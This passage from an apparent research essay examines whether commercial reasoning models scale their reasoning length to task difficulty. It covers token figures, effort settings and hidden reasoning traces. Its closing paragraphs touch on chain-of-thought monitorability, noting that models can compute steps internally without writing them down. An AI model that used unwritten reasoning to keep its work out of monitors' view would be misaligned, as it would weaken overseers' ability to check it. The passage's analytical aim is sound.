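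These descriptions don't explain what the models respond to when they adjust their reasoning. It could be the difficulty signal that probes find before the trace begins, the progress of the reasoning, or only the surface features of the question, as AdaptThink's behaviour on S1-Bench suggested. The companies have also disclosed little about the training. They may use length penalties, short examples for easy questions, or labels for settled answers like those in Settle, but outsiders can't tell which.

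The companies' advice suggests that their models don't fully adjust their reasoning to the task. Google recommends minimal or low thinking for simple tasks, such as answering "Where was DeepMind founded?" OpenAI recommends the "none" setting, in models that have it, for fast tasks that don't benefit from reasoning, such as classification. A model that adjusted perfectly would reason briefly on these requests at any setting, so users would gain nothing by choosing a lower one.

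### Measured length on easy and hard requests

The clearest figures from a developer are more than a year old. In September 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-Codex, a version trained further for programming, on requests from its own employees. It sorted the requests by the number of tokens the model generated, including hidden reasoning. In the tenth with the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer than GPT-5. In the tenth with the most, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing code.

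Better adjustment should produce this pattern, but the comparison has gaps. OpenAI sorted the turns by length, so the shortest tenth isn't necessarily the easiest. Employees may also have given the two models different work, and the result doesn't show whether the short responses were as good. A model that reasons much less than GPT-5 could still reason more than an easy request needs.

The companies' current guides contain no equivalent breakdown for 2026 models. OpenAI gives only a range, from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Even a few hundred tokens would be long for an S1-Bench question, although OpenAI probably meant the range to help users plan costs, not as a minimum.

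Independent figures exist for slightly older commercial models. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, ran several of them on MATH500 and the much harder AIME 2025. The table gives average tokens and accuracy:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 589, 88.6% | 1,714, 36.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 801, 86.0% | 1,907, 20.0% | 2.4 |
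| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1,274, 79.2% | 2,020, 10.0% | 1.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast (xAI) | 1,866, 74.8% | 9,361, 10.0% | 5.0 |

All four models wrote more on the harder test, but most of the ratios are probably too low. Two open-weight models in the same comparison averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved nothing, so every response must have hit a limit of that size. Gemini and Claude's averages on AIME are close to that limit, so many of their responses were probably cut off as well, which would explain Gemini's 10% accuracy. The figures for MATH500 are less distorted but may still be too low.

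MATH500 consists of competition problems, so this comparison doesn't cover very easy questions. Zhang and colleagues tested models on such questions using S1-Bench, but the commercial models in their study date from early 2025 and are several generations old.

The effect of the effort setting is easiest to study in gpt-oss because its weights are public. But Lugoloobi et al. and Hu and Wang reached different conclusions about whether more effort makes trace length follow difficulty more closely in that model.

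### Trivial questions in the developers' own examples

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to report results on any set of trivially easy questions. The closest substitute is the sample output in their developer documentation, which shows single responses chosen as illustrations.

In Google Cloud's example, a model has to solve $x^2+4x+4=0$. One sample response used 886 reasoning tokens. In another, according to the reasoning summary, the model factors the equation, calls the last step "trivial", and gets $x=-2$. It then solves the equation again with the quadratic formula and a third time by completing the square, and substitutes the answer back into the original equation. The same text appears under code for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so at least one label is wrong, and the response may well come from the older model.

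In OpenAI's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France at low effort. In its reasoning summary, the model calls the question "straightforward", considers adding a hint of the city's charm, and decides on a brief answer. Its final reply is one sentence. The identifiers in this sample appear to encode a date in July 2025, so it probably came from a model older than GPT-6.2 Astra, the model named in the accompanying code. Google reports 297 reasoning tokens for a logic puzzle about three people and three coloured houses, which takes three short deductions. Google's accompanying code uses Gemini 3.8 Flash.

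These samples show that commercial models have combined remarks about simplicity with repeated checking. They can't show how often this happens now.

### What the companies hide

Outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments on difficulty awareness with commercial models. OpenAI provides only an optional summary of the raw trace and a count of the reasoning tokens, which it bills as output. Google also bills for the full trace but returns only a summary. According to Docker, whose agent software works with Claude, the reasoning text is hidden by default in newer Claude models.

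Summaries are poor evidence of comments about difficulty in a model's reasoning. The word "straightforward" in OpenAI's example may come from the reasoning trace or from the software that summarised it. Google notes that a simple request can involve too little reasoning to produce a summary, so the easiest requests may also be missing from any collection of summaries.

Researchers can't train probes either, because the companies don't release the models' hidden states. Forced answers are hard to get because the usual method is to write the beginning of the model's reply, and Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that do this.

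A token limit does not force a model to answer. Google explains that the limit cuts off the response without making the model shorten its reasoning to fit, so the user may pay for the reasoning and receive an empty reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured this with the open-weight Qwen3-8B on grade-school problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning and never began its final answer.

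The remaining option is to send the same easy questions many times at each effort level and record the reported reasoning token counts. That would show how many reasoning tokens the default uses on trivial requests and whether low effort reduces that number.

Even this count omits some of the work. In agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, effort also affects how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At the higher effort levels, Anthropic has seen Fable 5.2 start additional copies of a model, called subagents, to review its work, which Fable 5.1 didn't do on the same tasks. Unnecessary checking can therefore move from the trace to other parts of a session, where it still costs money.

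Models can also reason without writing anything down, because they compute each token through many layers and can carry out several steps of a problem within those layers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

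If a newer model uses 40 tokens on a sum that took its predecessor 400, it may have stopped doing needless checks, or it may do part of the calculation without writing it out. Either change makes the response cheaper, but only the first would mean that the model had become better at stopping once it had the answer.
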